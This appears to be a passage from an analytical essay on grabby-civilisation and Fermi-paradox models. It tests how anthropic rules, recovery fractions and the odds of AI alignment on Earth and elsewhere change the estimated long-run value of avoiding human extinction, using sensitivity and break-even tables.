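| Anthropic rule: SSA to SIA | Chance that Earth is alone in the observable universe | 85% to under 0.1% | Yes |
| Decision theory: ignore copies of us, or count them | Recovery fraction | At most about 50%, to 84% | Yes |
| Prior on hard steps: bullish to bearish | Chance that Earth is alone, under SSA | 64% to 92% | No |
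| Long-lived stars: median limit on habitable lifetimes rises from 10 to 500 billion years | Chance that Earth is alone, under SSA | 85% to 58% | No |
| Visibility: expanders might be hidden (flat priors, some long-lived planets) | Chance that Earth is alone, under SSA | 59% to 40% | Yes |
| Expansion speed: 50% to 90% of light speed | Chance that an expander is visible, under SIA | 87.5% to 27% | Yes |
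| Fraction that expands: all to 1 in 100 | Gain from avoiding extinction | 0.08 to 0.0008 | No |
| Recovery fraction: 0 to 84% | Gain from avoiding extinction | 0.50 to 0.08 | No |
| Value of others' futures: 0.5 to 1 | Gain from avoiding extinction | 0.08 to −0.34 | Yes |
| Chance of alignment on Earth: 50% to 20% | Gain from avoiding extinction | 0.08 to −0.22 | Yes, unless others' odds fall too |

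The last column depends on each row's starting point. Raising the recovery fraction to 84% removes most of the gain from avoiding extinction, but the row is marked "no" because the gain stays just above zero. A modest change in another input would then make the gain negative.

The choice of anthropic rule affects the conclusion about whether Earth is alone more than any physical input does. It also determines which physical inputs matter. For example, assuming that advanced life can arise around red dwarfs would greatly change the result under SSA but hardly change it under SIA.

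In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) estimate the chance that a signal from another civilisation has reached Earth in the roughly 65 years that people have been able to detect one. Orange and red dwarfs make up about 89% of the stars in their model, and a "ferocity" factor multiplies the odds that primitive life around these dwarfs dies out before it becomes intelligent. If life around other stars is as likely to die out as to become intelligent, a factor of 10 raises the chance of dying out around the dwarfs from 50% to 91%. Harsher conditions around red dwarfs therefore mean fewer civilisations near Earth, whichever anthropic rule someone prefers.

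### Varying inputs separately and together

The table is a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, which changes one input while holding the others fixed. This makes it easy to read, but it can include combinations of inputs that the evidence rules out. A joint analysis varies all the inputs together and accounts for how they depend on each other.

Faster expansion leaves less of space empty if the rate at which expanders appear is held fixed, but not if that rate is refitted under SIA. Suppose expanders travel at half the speed of light and an average of one would have reached each point in space by now, which leaves 37% of space empty. Raising only the speed, to 90% of light speed, increases the average to 5.8 and leaves only 0.3% of space empty. But the model must also fit the fact that we find ourselves in an empty region. Under SIA, the best-fitting appearance rate falls by the same factor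 of 5.8, so 37% of space is empty again.

This happens because, in Olson and Ord's model, three unknowns affect the emptiness of space only through their product: the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, the fraction that expand, and the cube of their speed. The priors for the three are independent, but after the update, a high value for one makes high values for the others less likely.

Spahn and Teufl ran their model with many random combinations of values for its ten parameters (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median chance of contact was under 42%. When they assumed that habitable planets generally take about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation able to communicate between stars, as Earth did, the median was under 6%.

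That condition links several inputs. If primitive life has an even chance of dying out each time it appears, a planet goes through its lifeless and primitive stages twice on average before intelligence evolves. Those stages must therefore be shorter to match Earth's timetable. If an analysis raised only the extinction risk, its planets would develop more slowly than Earth did.

Drawing a model's inputs at random does not account for connections between them if each input is drawn separately. Cook's model uses separate priors for the longest habitable lifetime and the chance of passing every try-once step. He acknowledges that the two are probably related, since learning that red dwarfs have no habitable planets would be slight evidence that planets around Sun-like stars are often unsuitable too.

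### When everyone finds alignment hard

The most important connection in the payoff model is between Earth's chance of alignment and other civilisations' chance. If civilisations commonly lose control of their AI, Earth's expected future is worse, but so are the futures that other civilisations would create in its place. The next table assumes that aligned expansion is worth 1 wherever it starts.

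| Earth's chance of alignment | Gain from avoiding extinction if others' value stays at 0.5 | Gain if others face the same odds as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.22 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Someone who learned that alignment was much harder than expected, and lowered only Earth's odds of achieving it, would conclude that human survival made the long-run future worse. That might be right if the bad news was specific to Earth, such as unusually reckless competition between its AI developers, but not if it was about AI in general, because other civilisations would face the same difficulty. With Earth's odds at 20%, avoiding human extinction still improves the long-run future as long as other civilisations create less than about 0.24 per unit.

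Treating Earth's odds and others' average value as independent also exaggerates the risk of a negative result. Suppose each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If they vary independently, avoiding extinction has a 25% chance of doing harm on this measure, with a loss of 0.47. If they always match, that chance is zero. The average gain is 0.08 in both cases, so the connection between them mainly affects how confident we can be about the sign of the result.

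### Break-even points

Let *p* be Earth's chance of alignment, *m* the value of misaligned expansion, and *e* the value that others create per unit of space. When *e* is positive, avoiding extinction gains nothing once the recovery fraction reaches

(*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*) / *e*

The numerator of this fraction is the average value of an expansion from Earth. "None" in the table means the result is above 100%, so avoiding extinction has positive value no matter how much space others would take.

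| *p* | *m* | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.75 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 40% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0 | None | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | None | 100% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0 | None | None | None | 80% |

The recovery fraction has a break-even point below 100% only if others would do better on average than Earth. Switching between Riché's two main estimates of the fraction, 64% and 84%, changes the sign in only four of the table's twenty cells. The value of others' futures therefore deserves more attention than a more precise estimate of the recovery fraction.

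The other inputs have break-even points too. Starting from the middle case of *p* = 0.5, *m* = 0 and *e* = 0.5, avoiding extinction stops being a gain if any one of them crosses these values:

| Input | Recovery fraction of 64% | Recovery fraction of 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's chance of alignment | Below 32% | Below 42% |
| Value of misaligned expansion from Earth | Below −0.36 | Below −0.16 |
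| Value of others' futures | Above 0.78 | Above 0.60 |

The direction reverses for someone who expects all expansion to do harm. If expansion from Earth is worth −1 on average and expansion by others is worth −2, avoiding extinction is a gain when the recovery fraction is *above* 50%, because Earth's civilisation would then keep enough space from others who would do more harm with it.

The conclusion that alignment is worth more than avoiding extinction is less sensitive to assumptions. If misaligned expansion is worth nothing, aligning an expansion gains 1, while avoiding extinction gains at most *p* unless others would do harm. With a recovery fraction of 84% and *p* at 0.5, avoiding extinction gains more only if others' futures are worth less than about −0.60.

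### Does wider uncertainty raise the recovery fraction?

Riché argues that people who distrust the estimates of how common expanders are should expect more recovery, if they spread their extra uncertainty fairly over a wide range that includes a density of one expander per affectable universe.

A version with only three densities can test this. It uses Riché's simple model, in which all civilisations start at the same moment.

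| | Density 0.01 | Density 1 | Density 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery fraction | 0.5% | 42% | about 100% |
| Weight, ignoring copies | 0.995 | 0.632 | 0.010 |
| Weight, exact copies | 0.010 | 0.632 | 0.010 |
| Weight, copies at any date | 0.010 | 0.632 | 1.000 |

The first set of weights is the share of the space it can reach that a civilisation from Earth would hold. The last set multiplies this share by the density of civilisations, since more civilisations mean more copies. Exact copies must also see an empty sky. The example assumes that only 1 in 100 civilisations at our stage sees one in the most crowded world, while all of them do in the other two.

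Multiplying these weights by the probability of each density gives the average recovery fraction:

| Probability of densities 0.01, 1 and 100 | Ignoring copies | Exact copies | Copies at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.8% | 17% | 49% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 35% | 42% | 51% |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 48% | 77% | 99.6% |
| One third each | 17% | 42% | 77% |

Riché's claim holds for someone who starts out nearly sure that Earth is alone, since the recovery fraction rises from the first row to the last under all three sets of weights. The claim fails for someone who starts out nearly sure that space is crowded, because becoming less certain means giving more weight to worlds where nobody would replace us.

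For someone who starts near a density of 1, the effect of wider uncertainty depends on which copies count. It halves the recovery fraction if no copies count, and raises it by half if copies at any date count. If only exact copies count, it makes almost no difference, because both extremes get so little weight. Riché's published estimates already spread the probability over many orders of magnitude, so in the exact-copies case they should be fairly robust to further uncertainty, but there is little reason to expect them to rise.

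This also explains an apparent conflict with Sandberg and colleagues, who found that accounting for uncertainty makes an empty universe more likely. They were correcting single optimistic guesses, which is like starting in the third row. They also calculated probabilities, while Riché weights worlds by how much our choices matter in them. In the last row, the emptiest world has a 33% probability but only 1.5% of the total weight for exact copies.

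### Assumptions the models share

In several models, others would take most of Earth's territory if copies count, but these models are not independent. Finnveden and Cook both based their priors on work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, and Riché took his figures from Finnveden and Cook. Finnveden also used Armstrong and Sandberg's travel equations, while Cook followed Hanson and colleagues on star formation and planet lifetimes.

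If two models each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. If all of that 10% came from one assumption they shared, the chance that both were wrong would be 10%.

One such assumption is that civilisations start independently, except when an expander gets there first. The spread of life between stars, the subject of *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, would violate this assumption, because many civilisations could then be close together and share an origin. If expanders always started in close groups of three, at about the same time, each group would fill little more space than a single expander, so an average of three arrivals per point would leave about 37% of space empty instead of 5%. The Milky Way might also contain civilisations that share Earth's origin and could take over nearly all of Earth's territory after a short delay,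 even if the rest of the universe was empty. Cook says a future version of his model should include the spread of life between planets.

The main expansion models also reject the zoo hypothesis, the idea that expanders leave inhabited planets alone and hide from the inhabitants. This matters a great deal under SIA. As before, let *X* be the average number of expanders that would have reached each point by now, so that the number of observers like us is normally proportional to *X*e^(−*X*). If expanders hid from a share *z* of the planets like ours in their territory, it would instead be proportional to

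*X*[e^(−*X*) + *z*(1 − e^(−*X*))]

With *z* at 1%, a universe where *X* is 100 would contain almost three times as many observers like us as one where *X* is 1. SIA would then favour a universe that was already full, and a civilisation from Earth might have no unclaimed territory to settle. The zoo hypothesis may well deserve a very low prior probability, but a model that excludes it from the start can't show how low that probability needs to be.

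The assumption that expanders are visible is less secure than the assumption that there are no zoos, because expanders could be hard to see from afar and still prevent new civilisations from arising. Cook allows for such hidden expanders, but he does not treat our failure to find non-expanding civilisations as evidence. He says this evidence would count against worlds where life is common and few civilisations expand, the worlds SIA tends to favour. It could therefore weaken the argument that humanity is unlikely to expand.

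Most of the models also rely on Earth's history for their timing, either to set a delay for evolution or to estimate the number of hard steps. In Spahn and Teufl's results, the median chance of contact falls about sevenfold when other planets follow Earth's timetable. Finding life on planets of known age would provide evidence from beyond Earth about the early part of that timetable.
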